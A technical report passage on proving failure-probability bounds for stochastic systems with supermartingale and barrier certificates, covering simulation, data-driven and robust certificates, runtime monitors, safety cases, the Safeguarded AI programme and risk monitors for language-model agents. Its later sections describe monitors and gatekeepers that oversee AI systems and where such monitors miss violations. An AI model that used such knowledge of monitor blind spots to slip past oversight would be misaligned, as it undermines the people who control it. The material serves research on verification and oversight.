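When the search returns a bound that is too high to be useful, simulation can show whether the system fails often or the certificate is loose. If each run fails with probability $p$, then $n$ independent runs all succeed with probability $(1-p)^n$, which is below 5% once $p$ exceeds about $3/n$. So if none of the $n$ runs fails, we can state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at most $3/n$.

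To support a failure probability of one in a million by simulation, we need 3 million runs without a failure. For a drone that makes ten decisions a second, hour-long runs would take 108 billion steps in total. A certificate that proves the same bound needs no runs, and it can cover a whole set of starting states, while simulation covers only those it draws from.

A simulation also has to stop, so it measures failure only up to that time. Suppose we simulate the upward-drifting walk from 100, with 1,000 runs of 1,000 steps each. The probability that a run fails within 1,000 steps is about 0.0002, so most likely no run fails, and we would conclude that the failure probability is at most 0.003. That is correct for 1,000 steps, but over unlimited time the walk fails with probability 0.018.

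We can partly get around this by using the certificate at the end of each run. We freeze every run that fails, so that $V$ stays at 1 or more, and average $V$ over the states in which the runs end. The expected average is at most $V(s_0)$, because $V$ does not rise in expectation, and at least the true probability of ever failing, because $V$ bounds the remaining risk of the runs that survive. For a start at 10 and the certificate $0.98^x$, the original bound is 0.82. The expected average is 0.755 after 1,000 steps and 0.678 after 10,000, compared with a true value of 0.670, so most of the gap in the original bound comes from the certificate. Because the average is estimated from a sample of runs, the result holds only with some level of confidence.

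Simulation is less useful for catching a certificate that is slightly wrong. Simulating the walk from 10 for 1,000 steps gives a failure rate of about 0.59, which is consistent with the false bound of 0.668 from $0.9604^x$, but checking the certificate in exact arithmetic reveals the error.

### Checking it with a finite grid

Finite-state abstraction gives proven bounds without a certificate. A program divides a bounded part of the state space into cells and treats each cell as one state. The probability of moving from one cell to another depends on where in the first cell the system is, so the program computes a lower and an upper limit on that probability for each pair of cells. It then calculates the failure probability step by step, each time using the transition probabilities within these limits that are worst for safety to get an upper bound, or those that are best to get a lower bound.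 It counts leaving this part of the state space as failure to keep the upper bound valid.

The number of cells in an abstraction grows rapidly with the dimension, and Mazouz and colleagues add that bounds on the transition probabilities are hard to compute when the dynamics are nonlinear. Certificates don't need a grid, but they can become conservative when the engineer restricts the search to a convex problem.

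Certificates for the same system can differ greatly in tightness. For the earlier drone, which fails if its height error reaches 10 within 100 ticks, the two polynomial certificates gave bounds of 0.63 and 0.18, while the true failure probability is less than 0.002.

Here a larger error is never safer, so a simple abstraction is enough. After each tick, we round the size of the error up to the next multiple of 0.1, which leaves about 100 states and can only increase the probability of failure. The rounding adds less than 0.1 per tick, and the controller removes a tenth of the error per tick, so the accumulated effect stays below 1. The resulting bound is below 0.009, and rounding up to multiples of 0.05 instead brings it below 0.004. The calculation needs only a small table of probabilities because the system has a single variable.

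When the state space is unbounded and time is unlimited, a grid alone may give no useful upper bound on the failure probability. For example, the upward-drifting walk, cut off at 200, is certain to reach either 0 or 200. If leaving the grid counts as failure, the upper bound is 1, and moving the cut-off further out doesn't change this.

A crude certificate is enough to solve the problem. From 10, the walk reaches 0 before 200 with probability 0.6702 and reaches 200 first with probability 0.3298. From 200, the certificate $0.98^x$ bounds the remaining risk by 0.0176. The total is

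$$0.6702+0.3298\times0.0176\approx0.676,$$

compared with 0.82 from the certificate alone. The combination is itself a certificate. Below 200 its value is the result of this calculation for each starting state, and from 200 upwards it is $0.98^x$. An engineer with a loose bound can therefore compute accurately where the system spends its time and use a simple function for the rest.

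## Keeping the bound valid when the model is estimated or uncertain

A certificate proves a bound for a model, and a small error in the model can change the failure probability a great deal. Suppose an engineer believes that a random walk goes up with probability 0.55. The exact certificate is then $(45/55)^x$, which gives a probability of 0.134 of ever reaching 0 from 10. If the walk really goes up with probability 0.53, that probability is 0.301. If it goes up with probability 0.50, the walk reaches 0 with probability 1.

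The one-step check fails too. When the walk goes up with probability 0.53, the function $V(x)=(45/55)^x$ has

$$PV(x)=V(x)\left(0.53\times\tfrac{45}{55}+0.47\times\tfrac{55}{45}\right)\approx1.008\,V(x),$$

so it rises by 0.8% per step in expectation.

### One certificate for a set of models

To repair the proof, we require $PV\le V$ for every model in a set that we trust to contain the true one. For $V(x)=(47/53)^x$ and a walk that goes up with probability $p$,

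$$\frac{PV(x)}{V(x)}=p\,\tfrac{47}{53}+(1-p)\,\tfrac{53}{47}.$$

This ratio is 1 at $p=0.53$ and falls as $p$ grows, so the function is a certificate for every $p \ge 0.53$. It gives an upper bound of 0.301 on the failure probability when the process starts at 10. The bound holds even if $p$ changes from step to step, as long as it never drops below 0.53.

The engineer can get such a set from data. By Hoeffding's inequality, the share of upward steps among $n$ independent steps exceeds $p$ by $t$ or more with probability at most $e^{-2nt^2}$. For $t=0.02$, this is at most 5% once $n$ reaches 3,745. If 55% of the observed steps go up, she can state with 95% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.53. More data narrow the margin, but slowly:

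| Observed steps | Margin | Lowest $p$ covered | Failure bound from 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 600 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3,745 | 0.02 | 0.53 | 0.301 |
| 14,979 | 0.01 | 0.54 | 0.201 |
| 59,915 | 0.005 | 0.545 | 0.164 |

### Confidence in the data and probability over runs

The failure probability is at most 0.301 for future runs of any walk whose $p$ is at least 0.53. The 95% confidence level means that if the engineer repeated the whole study many times, her lower limit on $p$ would be correct in at least 95% of the repetitions.

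We can add the two probability bounds if she decides in advance to deploy the system only when her estimate is at least 0.55. Before she collects any data, the probability that she deploys the system and it fails is at most $0.301+0.05=0.351$. The 0.05 covers the case where the data are misleading, and the 0.301 covers failure when the certificate is valid.

This is not the probability of failure after she deploys the system. If $p$ is really 0.50, she will rarely get an estimate of 0.55, but whenever she does, the system she deploys is certain to fail. If she builds 1,000 robots from one misleading estimate, the failure bound is wrong for all of them.

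### Certificates that contain the unknown parameters

A parametric Markov decision process has transition probabilities that depend on parameters $u$. In *Supermartingale Certificates for Parametric MDPs*, Mallik and Žikelić (2026) make the unknown parameters part of the state by replacing each state $s$ with a pair $(s,u)$, in which $u$ never changes. The result is an ordinary Markov decision process, so the existing proof rules apply, and the certificate becomes a function $V(s,u)$.

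For the walk, we can take $V(x,p)=((1-p)/p)^x$. This gives a bound of 0.134 at $p=0.55$ and 0.301 at $p=0.53$, whereas $(47/53)^x$ gives 0.301 for both. The bound from $V(x,p)$ requires $p$ to stay fixed throughout the run, because the one-step check does not cover a change in $p$.

The certificate proves that the requirement holds with at least a given probability for every parameter value $u$ in a region and every initial state. One version proves this for some controller, and the other proves it for all controllers. In the first version, the controller's action may depend on $u$, so an engineer who doesn't know $u$ can use that controller only if its formula doesn't contain $u$.

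The software uses the template method and the solvers Z3 and MathSAT to search for polynomials. To map a whole parameter space, it tries to prove the requirement for a box of parameter values. If that fails, it tries to prove the opposite claim, and if that fails too, it halves the box and repeats.

All the experiments use variants of one system,

$$s'=s+a+u_1+u_2W,$$

where the controller picks $a$ between 0 and 0.6 and $W$ is uniformly distributed between $-0.75$ and $0.25$. The state starts between 2 and 3, stops moving once it leaves the interval from 0 to 100, and should reach 90 with probability at least 0.9. With both parameters ranging from $-1$ to $1$, MathSAT took 177 seconds to classify 87.5% of the parameter space. Z3 took 214 seconds to classify 60% and had not reached 70% after 15 minutes.

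The paper prints two of the certificates. One covers $u_1$ from 0.25 to 0.5 with $u_2=1$, where the controller always chooses $a=0.6$. It is valid, but the case is easy because the state rises by at least 0.1 at every step and is certain to reach 90. The other is wrong as printed. It is meant to show that, for $u_1$ from $-0.25$ to $-0.125$ and $u_2=1$, the state stays at 90 or below with probability at least 0.1 under every controller. But if $u_1=-0.125$ and the controller always chooses 0.6, the state rises by 0.225 per step on average. The certificate rises with it, and the state is almost certain to pass 90.

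### Sets of noise distributions

Often the engineer doesn't know the shape of the noise distribution, so she can't describe it with a few parameters. She can instead require the one-step condition to hold for every distribution close to a nominal one. A common measure of closeness is the Wasserstein distance. Moving probability $q$ over a distance $r$ contributes $qr$, and the Wasserstein distance is the smallest total needed to turn one distribution into the other.

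Suppose the walk's nominal step is $+1$ with probability 0.55 and $-1$ with probability 0.45, but the true steps can be any numbers between $-1$ and $1$. Failure now means reaching 0 or below. Among step distributions within distance 0.04 of the nominal one, the worst for $V(x)=(47/53)^x$ moves probability 0.02 from $+1$ to $-1$. This is because $V$ is convex, so the longest move raises its expected value most per unit of distance. This gives the walk with $p=0.53$, for which $PV=V$, so the bound of 0.301 holds for every step distribution within that distance.

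In *Distributionally Robust Control Synthesis for Stochastic Systems with Safety and Reach-Avoid Specifications*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2025) compute controllers under such conditions for a finite horizon. They model the uncertainty as an opponent who picks a new distribution from the set at every step, after seeing the state and the action. This covers noise that changes over time but is pessimistic if the distribution is unknown but fixed. For safety, they replace the exact calculation with a barrier certificate, which they find by sum-of-squares programming.

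To get the set from data, the engineer can use the distribution of her samples as the nominal one. For one noise variable between $-1$ and $1$, the Dvoretzky–Kiefer–Wolfowitz inequality guarantees with 95% confidence that the true distribution is within a distance of 0.04 of the nominal one if she has 4,612 independent samples. With $d > 2$ noise variables, halving the distance takes about $2^d$ times as many samples.

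### Barrier certificates from noise samples

Another approach uses the samples directly in the search for a certificate, without the set of distributions. *PAC Finite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Disturbance Distributions* (Wu, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) assumes that the engineer knows the update equation $f$ but has only $M$ independent samples of the noise. "PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct", where "probably" refers to the confidence in the data and "approximately" to the remaining probability of failure.

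They look for a function $h$ that is at most 0 outside the safe set and satisfies

$$h(f(x,d))\ge\gamma\,h(x),\qquad 0<\gamma<1,$$

at every safe state $x$ and for every sampled disturbance $d$. None of the sampled disturbances can then push the system out of the region where $h>0$. A new disturbance might, but scenario optimisation, a theory of convex problems with sampled constraints, limits how likely this is. If $h$ is linear in its $m$ coefficients and

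$$M\ge\frac{2}{\varepsilon}\left(\ln\frac1\delta+m\right),$$

then with confidence $1-\delta$ the system stays in the region for one step with probability at least $1-\varepsilon$, from every state in the region. It therefore stays there for $k$ steps with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^k$.

For ten coefficients, 95% confidence and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this takes about 26,000 samples and proves a safety probability of 0.905 over 100 steps. Raising the confidence to 99.9999% increases the number of samples only to about 47,600, because $\delta$ appears inside a logarithm. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.0001 multiplies the number of samples by ten.

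The paper also derives sample sizes from two other parts of learning theory. The table compares them for ten coefficients and 95% confidence.

| Method | Error allowed | Samples | What it covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scenario optimisation | 0.001 in probability | 26,000 | Many steps, all states in the region |
| VC dimension | 0.001 in probability | 552,000 | One step from a state fixed in advance |
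| Rademacher complexity | 0.01 in the expected value | 198,000 | One step from a state fixed in advance |

The method in the last row assumes that the coefficient vector and the vector of terms it multiplies both have length at most 1. It checks the usual condition on the expected value but replaces $PV$ with an average over the samples, so the condition does not have to hold for each sampled disturbance separately.

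A guarantee for a state fixed in advance does not extend to a whole run, because the run may visit other states where the same data can be misleading. Wu and colleagues leave this extension to future work, except for piecewise linear systems.

A related problem arises when the search for a certificate and the check of that certificate use the same data. *Data-driven verification and synthesis of stochastic systems via barrier certificates* (2021) gives a confidence of at least $1-\sigma^2/\delta^2$ that its sampled averages are accurate enough, where $\sigma^2$ bounds their variance and $\delta$ is the error allowed. This bound has the form of Chebyshev's inequality, which applies to a function chosen before anyone sees the data. Wu and colleagues warn that several earlier papers apply the inequality to certificates chosen from the data, which needs further justification. For example, if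 100 invalid candidates each independently have a 5% chance of passing a check, at least one passes with probability 0.994. Checking the chosen certificate on fresh samples removes this selection effect.

### Unlimited time from finitely many samples

The bound $(1-\varepsilon)^k$ tends to 0 as $k$ grows, so it gives no useful guarantee over unlimited time. Wu, Ong and Xue (2026) solve this in *PAC Infinite-Time Safety Guarantees for Stochastic Systems with Unknown Probabilistic Distributions* by splitting the run into two parts. They find a robust invariant set, which no possible disturbance can push the system out of, then use samples to bound the probability of reaching it safely.

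For the second part they require $h$ to grow by a factor $\gamma>1$ at each step outside the invariant set. If $h$ is at least $\beta$ at the start and never exceeds $H$ outside that set, the growth can last for at most

$$K=\lfloor\log_\gamma(H/\beta)\rfloor+1$$

steps. The system is then safe forever with probability at least $(1-\varepsilon)^K$, with the same confidence and sample size as before. For $H/\beta=100$, $\gamma=1.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.001$, this gives $K=49$ and a probability of 0.952.

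The invariant set is not just a convenience. The paper proves that if the safe set is closed and bounded, the system can stay in it forever with positive probability only if it contains a robust invariant set. Without such a set, some sequence of disturbances leads out from every state. Since the dynamics are continuous, there are then a number of steps $N$ and a probability $c>0$ such that, from every safe state, the system leaves within $N$ steps with probability at least $c$. It can't avoid this forever. (The upward-drifting walk has no such set, but its safe states are unbounded.)

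To find the invariant set, the engineer has to know every disturbance that can occur, and she can't learn this from samples. A gust with probability one in a million has a 97% chance of not appearing in 26,000 samples. If such a gust can push the system out of the invariant set, it will eventually do so.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction needs no model of how the errors arise. The engineer measures an error score in each of $n$ calibration runs, such as the largest gap in a run between the model's prediction and the true next state, and takes the $\lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha) \rceil$-th smallest score. If a new run is exchangeable with the calibration runs, meaning that reordering all the runs would not change their joint distribution, its score is at most this value with probability at least $1-\alpha$. *Statistical Guarantees in Data-Driven Nonlinear Control* (2025) uses such a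 bound on model error in controllers based on Lyapunov and barrier functions, over a finite horizon.

If a certificate remains valid for every error up to the chosen score, the total failure probability is at most $\alpha$ plus the certificate's bound. This $\alpha$ averages over both the calibration data and the new run, so the coverage for a particular calibration set can be lower than $1-\alpha$. *Statistically Assuring Safety of Control Systems using Ensembles of Safety Filters* (2025) explains that this coverage follows a Beta distribution. With 99 calibration runs and $\alpha=0.05$, the coverage is below 0.91 for about 5% of calibration sets. With 999 runs, that threshold rises to about 0.938. An engineer who wants to state the confidence in the calibration set separately from the failure probability of a new run can choose a smaller $\alpha$, so that the coverage is at least 0.95 for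 most calibration sets.

Conformal prediction is less useful for very rare failures. The rank exceeds $n$ unless $n$ is at least $(1-\alpha)/\alpha$, so $\alpha=0.01$ requires at least 99 runs and $\alpha=10^{-6}$ requires at least 999,999.

Some researchers apply the method to the certificate itself. *Safe and Stable Neural Network Dynamical Systems for Robot Motion Planning* (2025) tests a learned certificate's conditions at randomly drawn states. The resulting guarantee is about a random state, so the conditions could still fail in a small region that every run must cross. The sampled neural certificates of Kong and colleagues have the same limitation.

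### When the controller cannot see the state

So far the controller has used the exact state, but a robot often has to estimate its state from camera images. If the estimate is off by $e$, the controller computes its action from the wrong state, which changes the system's transitions. The engineer can treat $e$ as part of the noise if she knows its distribution given the state, or require the one-step condition to hold for every $e$ up to a limit.

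This distribution is hard to write down for a neural network that reads images. *Conformal Safety Shielding for Imperfect-Perception Agents* (Scarbro, Imrie et al., 2025) uses conformal prediction to turn each image into a set of possible states. A shield then permits only actions that are acceptable in every state in the set.

They tested this on a simulated robot that follows the centre line of a taxiway, with 15 possible states and 5,500 images, and used 15% of the images for calibration. When they raised the coverage from 0.95 to 0.995, the robot left the taxiway or turned too far less frequently. But the sets also became larger, so the robot got stuck more often because no action was acceptable in every state in the set.

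The paper does not prove a failure bound for this shield. The calibration images came from robots in random positions, but the shielded robot's positions follow a different distribution, so the coverage guarantee may not hold for it. Even if it held, coverage of 0.995 per image would allow the true state to fall outside the set at least once in 30 steps with probability up to 0.15. If perception is perfect, each permitted action carries a risk of at most $\lambda$, and the robot never gets stuck, the paper bounds the probability of failure within $n$ steps by $1-(1-\lambda)^n$. For the strictest shield in the experiments, with $\lambda=0.1$, this bound is 0.96 after 30 steps.

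### Noise that is not independent

Hoeffding's inequality and the sample-size formulas assume independent samples. Suppose the weather fixes the walk's probability of stepping up for the whole run, at 0.65 on half of all days and 0.45 on the others. A walk from 10 then reaches 0 with probability 0.50, because it is certain to reach 0 on the days when the probability is 0.45. If the probability were 0.55 every day, the average of the two, the walk would reach 0 with probability 0.134.

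If the engineer takes all 3,745 steps from one good day, she will probably estimate $p$ at about 0.65 and certify a failure probability of about 0.005. More steps from the same day would only make her more confident in the wrong number. She has to sample many days and treat each as one observation, or include the weather in the state. A certificate for a set of models also works, provided the set contains the transition probabilities for every kind of weather, not just their average over the days.

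### Monitoring a certificate after deployment

A correct model can become outdated when a motor wears or the floor gets slippery. *Runtime Monitoring of Supermartingale Certificates* (Giacobbe, Henzinger and colleagues, 2026) presents a monitor that checks the one-step condition while the system runs. The monitor bets against the certificate, starting with a wealth of 1 and staking a fraction $\lambda$ of its current wealth before each step. The step's score $W$ is the amount by which the change in $V$ exceeds the certificate's limit, divided by a bound on how far the change can fall below that limit, so $W\ge-1$. The monitor then multiplies its wealth by $1+\lambda W$.

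While the certificate is valid, the expected score is at most 0, so the wealth is a non-negative supermartingale. If an alarm is raised when the wealth reaches 20, the probability of a false alarm is at most 5% by Ville's inequality, however long the system runs.

There is no similar guarantee that the alarm comes before the walk reaches 0. For the walk with certificate $(47/53)^x$, an upward step scores $-1$ and a downward step about 1.13. If the upward probability drops to 0.45, the best fixed stake is about 0.15, and the wealth takes roughly 240 steps on average to reach the alarm level of 20. A walk that starts at 100 takes about 1,000 steps to reach 0, so the alarm usually comes first. But a walk that starts at 10 always reaches 0 before the alarm, because the wealth is still below 5 when the walk gets there.

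The monitor can also test the condition only in states the system visits. In one of the paper's examples, a robot starts 10 units from its target and moves 0.01 units per step, forwards or backwards. Between 7 and 3 units from the target, a slope makes it slip backwards more often than the model assumes. The robot takes about 600 steps to reach the slope, and the monitor has nothing to detect until then. In the experiments, stakes that gave more weight to recent observations and to nearby states detected such local violations better.

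An alarm can go off even when the system still meets its requirement. On a gentle slope, the robot moves forward more slowly than the certificate requires, but it still moves forward on average and is certain to reach its target. The engineer can then look for a new certificate that allows for the slope.

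## Using the bounds in the safety case of an autonomous agent

A safety case is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. A supermartingale certificate can supply one step of that argument by proving an upper bound on the probability that the modelled system violates its requirement. The engineer still has to argue that the model matches the real system and that the requirement covers the harm people want to avoid.

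### A safety case for a robot near a stairwell

Suppose a robot moves one metre at a time along a corridor that has a stairwell at one end, and let $x$ be its distance from the stairwell in metres. In a log of 8,635 independent steps, 55% led away from the stairwell. If $p$ is the probability that a step leads away, Hoeffding's inequality gives 99.9% confidence that $p$ is at least 0.53. The function $V(x)=(47/53)^x$ is a certificate for every such $p$, and $V(77)$ is just below $10^{-4}$. The safety case can therefore state, with the same 99.9% confidence, that the probability of a robot ever falling is at most $10^{-4}$ if it starts at least 77 metres from the stairwell.

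Next, a colleague checks the certificate with a short program that shares no code with the search. The program confirms in exact arithmetic that $V$ is never negative, that $V(0)=1$, and that $V$ does not rise in expectation for any $p\ge0.53$. Such checks are worthwhile because, among the published certificates in earlier sections, one had a reversed sign, one left out some states, and one was wrong as printed.

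The claim also rests on assumptions that no proof can establish, and each needs its own evidence.

| Assumption | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Every step leads away from the stairwell with probability at least 0.53, whatever happened before. | The log, and a comparison of different days, floors and battery levels |
| The robot starts at least 77 metres out. | A position check that blocks any mission that would start closer |
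| Every fall counts as reaching 0. | A review of the label by someone who did not write it |
| The robot runs the software that produced the log. | A digital fingerprint of the software, which the robot compares at start-up |

In *Safeguarded AI*, the May 2026 plan of a British research programme, Ammann expects people to spend more of their effort on tables like this one. As computers take over the search for proofs, people still have to trust the specification and the assumptions. She also raises the problem in the last row. A regulator who did not take part in the verification needs a reason to believe that the proof is about this system and not another.

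### Failure budgets

If the robot runs 1,000 missions, each with a failure probability of at most $10^{-4}$, the probability that at least one fails is at most $1{,}000\times10^{-4}=0.1$. This is because the probability that at least one of several events happens is at most the sum of their probabilities (the union bound). The missions need not be independent, and if they are, the bound improves only slightly, to about 0.095. The bound holds only if every mission starts in a state that the certificate covers.

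To keep the total failure probability over 1,000 missions below 0.001, the engineer needs a bound of $10^{-6}$ per mission, so the robot has to start at least 115 metres out.

Several requirements can share one budget. For example, she might allow $5\times10^{-5}$ for falls, $3\times10^{-5}$ for collisions and $2\times10^{-5}$ for a flat battery, which add up to $10^{-4}$ per mission. The three certificates must hold for the same controller. Their sum is then a certificate for all three requirements, because it is at least 1 when any requirement first fails and does not rise in expectation before then.

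The chance that the log is misleading enters the budget only once, because a misleading log invalidates the bound for every mission. If the engineer deploys the robot only when at least 55% of the logged steps lead away from the stairwell, the total bound for 1,000 missions, calculated before she collects the log, is $0.1+0.001=0.101$. Adding the 0.001 to the bound for each mission instead would give 1.1, which is useless because a probability can't exceed 1.

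Bounds on the risk of a single step add up quickly over a run. To keep the total risk of a 30-step run to at most $10^{-4}$, even with perfect perception, the shield of Scarbro and colleagues would have to limit the risk of each action to about $3.3 \times 10^{-6}$, far below the limit of 0.1 in their strictest experiment.

### Backup controllers

The engineer may want to use a controller she cannot analyse, such as a large neural network. Ammann describes an arrangement in which a runtime monitor switches from the main controller to a simpler backup, and the certificate covers the combination.

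The certificate then requires a model of only the backup controller. Suppose the corridor robot's backup controller moves as in the model above, with $p\ge0.53$, and the monitor hands over control when the robot reaches 77 metres. The robot cannot have fallen before then, whatever the main controller did, because it moves only one metre at a time. After that, it falls with probability at most $V(77)$, so the bound of $10^{-4}$ holds for every main controller.

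This works only if the monitor can measure the robot's position and the robot cannot jump past the switching point. For a drone in gusty wind, the monitor has to switch early enough that one bad step still leaves the drone in a state where $V$ is small. If the main controller gets control back, each new handover can add another $10^{-4}$ to the bound, so ten handovers in a mission raise it to 0.001.

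### Monitoring as evidence

A monitor that bets against the certificate can add evidence after deployment, but the absence of an alarm is weak evidence that the certificate holds. Giacobbe and colleagues tested their monitor with a false-alarm limit of 5% and 50 runs per setting. In a model of a heated building that lost 12% of its heating, the version that gives more weight to nearby states raised an alarm in all 50 runs, after a median of 732 observations, while the versions that ignored location never raised one. In another system, weakening the controller by 5% made the one-step condition fail at every step, but no version of the monitor raised an alarm in more than 19 of the 50 runs. When the controller was weakened by 20%, all versions detected every violation.

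In tests of 16 learned controllers with neural certificates under changed dynamics, the best version raised alarms in 43% of runs, compared with about 11% for the others.

The paper gives a formula for how long detection can take. Suppose the monitor's expected score is at least $\varepsilon$ at every observation during a violation, and no score exceeds 1. A monitor that still has all its starting wealth and stakes $\varepsilon/2$ each time raises an alarm with probability at least $1-\gamma$ within

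$$N\ge\frac{8}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{1}{\delta\gamma}$$

observations, where $\delta$ is the false-alarm limit. For $\varepsilon=\delta=\gamma=0.05$, this is about 19,200 observations. An engineer can compare such a number with the length of a mission before she counts the monitor as a safeguard.

A monitor can also test the model itself. *Anytime-Valid Monitoring of Robust Stochastic Models* (2026) uses a betting process whose wealth cannot grow in expectation under any distribution the model allows, so an alarm is evidence against all of those distributions.

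### Tests on robots and vehicles

The experiments in earlier sections tested certificates on equations and in simulation. The models of pendulums, aircraft and walking robots had at most a few variables, and none of the experiments showed that a bound held on a physical machine.

The taxiing study by Scarbro and colleagues is closer to a real system because it includes a neural network that reads camera images. To calculate the overall probability of failure, they replaced the camera and the network with a table of how often each true position led to each set of predicted positions. The result therefore depends on how well the test images represent what the aircraft would see on a taxiway. Scarbro and colleagues suggest returning to manual control when the shield permits no action, so a safety case would also have to show that a human can take over in time.

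Formal verification has worked on real vehicles, but for a different kind of claim. Ammann cites HACMS, a programme of the US defence research agency DARPA, in which verified software components withstood sustained attacks by testers, including on a manned helicopter. Those proofs concerned the correctness of code and did not bound the probability that the helicopter would crash in bad weather.

### Guaranteed Safe AI and the Safeguarded AI programme

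*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple and colleagues, 2024) proposes building similar arguments for much more capable AI systems from three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, a specification states which effects are acceptable, and a verifier provides a proof that the system meets the specification in the world model. For the systems in the earlier sections, the world model is a Markov decision process, the specification is a temporal-logic requirement with a probability attached, and a certificate with its checker serves as the verifier.

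The UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA) funds work on this approach through a £59 million programme (ARIA, *Safeguarded AI*). The original plan, by the programme's first director (Dalrymple, 2024, *Safeguarded AI*), aimed to show that advanced AI could do valuable work in safety-critical fields under mathematical guarantees, and so build agreement that developers should deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper" that verifies its output.

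One of the funded projects is "Supermartingale Certificates for Temporal Logic", which ARIA lists under Mirco Giacobbe at the University of Birmingham. Alessandro Abate at Oxford leads a separate project on the formal certification of AI agents. ARIA's page gives no separate aims for the supermartingale project, but the theory group as a whole aims to define languages for world models, probabilistic specifications, neural controllers and proof certificates that a computer can check efficiently. The programme partly funded at least one result in this report, the complete certificates based on absorbing regions, for which Abate and Ichtchenko acknowledge its support.

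In November 2025, ARIA dropped the programme's plan to give £18 million to a non-profit organisation to develop AI systems that could use the programme's tools. It stopped the selection and put the money into the mathematical tools instead. In the interview *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (ARIA, 2025), Dalrymple said that general-purpose models had improved faster than he expected and would probably soon have many of the necessary abilities anyway. He also thought it more likely than not that no applicant would have succeeded.

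In 2026, Nora Ammann took over as director, and Dalrymple became an adviser. ARIA dropped its planned second round of projects on physical systems and made cybersecurity the first area of application. A funding call for this work was open until 1 July. Ammann writes that timely international agreement on gatekeepers has become less likely, so the programme, which ends in late 2027, now aims to make society more resilient.

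The new plan still lists reach-avoid supermartingales and barrier functions among the certificates to be supported, and the theory projects kept their contracts. But supermartingales are most useful for systems with random physical disturbances, and the programme has postponed its largest tests on such systems.

### Objections and replies

Many critics doubt that anyone can write an adequate world model. No engineer would trust an update equation for a robot that works among people, let alone one for an AI system with internet access. One reply is to certify a set of models rather than one. Ammann wants modelling languages that can express both known probabilities and uncertainty that nobody can quantify with a probability. Another reply is to model only the backup controller, as in the corridor example, and restrict the machine to places where that model holds. These replies are convincing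 for a warehouse or a taxiway, where the designer controls much of the environment. They are much less convincing for a system that can act almost anywhere, because even a large set of models may omit something that matters.

Harm can also be hard to specify. *BarrierSteer* (2026) presents a method that steers a language model's internal state away from regions associated with unsafe text, and states that the method gives no worst-case guarantee. A guarantee would need a barrier that matches the safety of the text for every possible prompt and answer. The method's barrier comes from finite data, and a state it classifies as safe can still lead to unsafe text. A supermartingale condition on that internal state would have the same problem, because the proof would rely on the barrier's definition of safety, which can differ from whether the text is safe.

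The usual reply is to specify concrete events, such as a collision or a deleted database. This makes the claim precise but leaves out harms that nobody listed. Where some harm would occur even without the system, Ammann suggests bounding the system's effect relative to doing nothing. If a bad outcome has probability at most 0.021 with a medical scheduling system and at least 0.020 without it, the system adds at most 0.001 to the probability. This requires an upper bound for the model with the system and a lower bound for the model without it. The method doesn't settle who decides whether 0.001 is acceptable, but Ammann treats this as a question for the people affected.

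Scale is a further problem, since neural verification already took almost 32 hours for a regular system with five variables. Ammann argues that AI can do the difficult search, while a small trusted program checks the result with far less computation. That is true of a polynomial certificate that comes with its sums of squares, because checking it takes only algebra. It is less true of a neural certificate, because the check itself can require a number of grid cells that grows exponentially with the dimension, however good the search is.

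Splitting a large system into parts would help if the guarantees for the parts can be combined. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that researchers are producing safety mechanisms for agents based on language models faster than the theory needed to combine and certify them.

A more abstract objection comes from computability theory. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) models agents as Turing machines and shows, under mild conditions, that any method that certifies only safe agents fails to certify some safe agent, even among those that always halt. This resembles the earlier result that no algorithm can confirm termination for every program that ends with probability 1. But the agents such a method does certify are still safe, and an engineer needs a certificate for only one agent and can design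 that agent to make certification easier. For a finite model with known probabilities and a fixed number of steps, a computer can calculate the failure probability.

### Language-model agents

In September 2026, OpenAI called for safety cases before frontier training runs. Existing probabilistic methods address the narrower question of how likely a language-model agent is to do something unsafe during a task. Such an agent reads text, chooses a tool call (such as running a program or deleting a file), reads the result and chooses again. Its full state includes everything it has read, so researchers replace that state with a few facts and estimate a finite model.

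*AgentGuard* (Koohestani, 2025) builds a Markov decision process while the agent runs. Developers define the states and actions, the software updates the transition probabilities from observed frequencies, and Storm, a model checker similar to PRISM, computes probabilities such as the agent's chance of eventually succeeding. The demonstration uses an agent that repairs software bugs. In an illustrative example, after forming a hypothesis, the agent searches the code with probability 75% and looks for similar function calls with probability 25%. The paper gives no measured safety results.

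The maximum probability of success computed for a Markov decision process assumes that the agent takes the best action in every state. An agent that chooses badly can do much worse, so this number can't serve as a lower bound on its probability of success. Koohestani notes that runtime verification cannot prove properties of paths it has not observed.

A month earlier, *Pro2Guard* (Wang and Sun, 2025) estimated a Markov chain from recorded runs of an agent. While the agent works, the software looks up the probability that the agent will eventually reach an unsafe state and intervenes if it exceeds a threshold. Wang and Sun tested the software on simulated household agents and on autonomous vehicles.

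| Setting | Result |
|---|---|
| Household agent, threshold 0.1, stop when risk is high | Enforced safety on 93.6% of unsafe tasks; the agent completed 17.54% of tasks |
| Household agent, asked to reconsider when risk is high | Enforced safety on 65.37% of unsafe tasks; the agent completed 80.4% of tasks |
| Autonomous vehicle, threshold 0.3 | Predicted all violations, 0.77 to 38.66 seconds ahead |

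*Pro2Guard* guarantees that, with enough independent runs, the estimated probability of reaching an unsafe state is close to the true one with high confidence. The guarantee applies to the tasks and environments the runs came from. It does not bound the failure probability once the software intervenes, because interventions change the agent's behaviour.

The estimated risk also depends on what the model's state includes. In one example, someone tells a household agent to heat a fork in a microwave. At the start, the model gives a probability of 0.04 of reaching the unsafe state, which is below the threshold of 0.05. The probability rises to 0.34 only when the fork is inside the microwave. The starting estimate is an average over many tasks because the state doesn't include the instruction. For this instruction, the risk at the start is clearly much higher.

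Work of this kind is still rare. The survey *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026) found no study in its collection that checks a language-model agent's plans against PCTL formulas, as PRISM does. Koohestani does mention one system, VeriPlan, that uses PRISM to check plans against a user's constraints.

As of October 2026, no published method seems to search for a supermartingale certificate over the states of a language-model agent. Some statistical methods for language models do use supermartingales. For example, *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) uses one to control the error rate among the answers a system acts on. The value of this supermartingale depends on the errors so far, and it does not show which states are dangerous.

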